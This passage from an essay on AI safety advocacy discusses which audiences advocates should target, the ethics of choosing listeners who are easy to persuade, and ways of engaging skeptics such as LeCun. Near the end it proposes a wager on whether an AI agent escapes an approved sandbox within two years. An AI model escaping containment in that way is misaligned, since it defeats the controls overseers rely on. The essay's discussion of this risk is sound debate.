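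Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a similar position. Its 2024 communications strategy named policymakers as its main audience, followed by their advisers and the general public. MIRI neither expected nor thought it needed to convince a large majority of AI experts. It still planned to keep talking to very technical people, partly because they make the firmest supporters, but more importantly for "putting ourselves on trial". A movement that stops trying to win over most experts still needs technical people to test its claims, because policymakers often cannot.

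Safety researchers already accept some of their critics' complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts in AI safety what mistakes the field had made, and one of the most common answers was that it had relied too much on theoretical argument. Critics of Bengio and Tegmark had said much the same after the Munk Debate.

The strongest critic may not be the most famous, though. A superforecaster, or an unknown specialist with time to read, could test an argument just as well and has no public position to protect. Safety researchers who want their mistakes corrected therefore have reason to seek out good critics, and LeCun is only one candidate. He can offer long experience of building AI systems and a specific plan for making them obedient. Researchers could look for a flaw in that plan, and if they found none, they would have learned something important.

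### The ethics of choosing listeners

Choosing listeners because they are easier to persuade sounds like a salesman's reasoning. A student may be easy to convince because she knows less or defers to whoever is talking to her, and someone promoting a false view would choose her for the same reasons. She also has more to lose if the advice is bad, since changing topics can end a doctoral student's career, while a tenured professor risks very little by agreeing.

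An advocate can reply that every teacher prefers willing learners, and that doctoral students are adults trained largely in criticising arguments. A person may be easy to persuade because she has not made up her mind, which is not a weakness. Grace suspected that immovable skeptics are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter, and that people with less intellectual status at stake accept the danger more readily. A famous skeptic is free to make his own case to his colleagues and students, but he has no right to veto what else they hear.

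The reply is convincing if the advocate chooses people because they are willing to weigh evidence, but not if she chooses them because they can't judge it. As a check, she can ask whether she tells a student which people disagree with her and where to read the best objections, and whether she is willing to explain why she approached him in particular. If so, she is probably treating him fairly. This check is especially useful with younger researchers, who may not know the objections.

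Advocates who adapt their message to the audience face a related problem. Sherman, whose main concern is existential risk, described people's everyday worries about AI as "side roads" to it. Using those worries to lead people to existential risk is honest only if he wants to solve the everyday problems too. MIRI chose to state its whole view bluntly, even if that meant losing some invitations, and looked for writers who would use only valid arguments.

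Choosing only influential listeners is also open to objection. In the Transformer essay, Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and helped found a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, asks how anyone can design a solution for people like him without hearing from them. If AI threatens everyone, people have a claim to hear about it even if they cannot influence a laboratory, and a calculation of returns omits that claim.

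### Mixed approaches

The model compares whole campaigns, but an outreach worker can divide her time. In the original example, ten conversations change 1.5 researchers on average, so a letter to a skeptic that takes the same amount of work is worth writing if it raises the chance of a reversal by more than about 1.7 percentage points. A second letter with the same arguments would add much less. She could reasonably write one good letter and spend the other nine tenths of her time on other people.

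She could also answer the skeptic in public, mainly for the benefit of his audience. They are more likely to see a reply in the same newspaper or thread than one on a safety forum. The reply should be courteous, because many of them presumably like him. It also has to address what he believes. Safety researchers complained when LeCun attacked an argument they do not make, and they do the same to him if they ignore his plan for controlling AI and call him a denier.

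A private talk with a skeptic has no onlookers to win or lose. Someone he respects, such as an old colleague, has to hold it, and both must keep it confidential, because a leaked concession could embarrass him as much as a public reversal. The colleague can also seek less than a reversal. LeCun already accepts some regulation of products, so a colleague might ask him which tests he would require. Agreement on testing could bring part of *S* at a much higher *p*.

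Written replies suit technical disagreements because each side has time to check the other's reasoning. Grace's essay, for example, lists objections she had heard to slowing AI down, quotes some of the people who made them, and answers many of the objections. Such a reply has to be precise enough for the skeptic to point to the step he rejects. Byrnes recommends continuing the research that may produce more rigorous arguments for the danger, "if indeed it's likely". That work would help with every audience, and it could also show that the danger is smaller than he thinks.

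Joint work on what would settle the disagreement demands the most from both sides, because they have to agree in advance on an event, a deadline and a judge. For example, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes for the attack on Hugging Face. He and a safety researcher could choose security engineers to decide whether a sandbox is good enough. Each could then write down how much their estimate of the danger would change if an AI agent escaped from an approved sandbox within two years, and how much it would change if none did.

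LeCun would concede nothing by taking part, and his followers would have a prediction to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's project suggests that neither side should expect one result to end the argument. If LeCun declined, a less famous skeptic could take his place.
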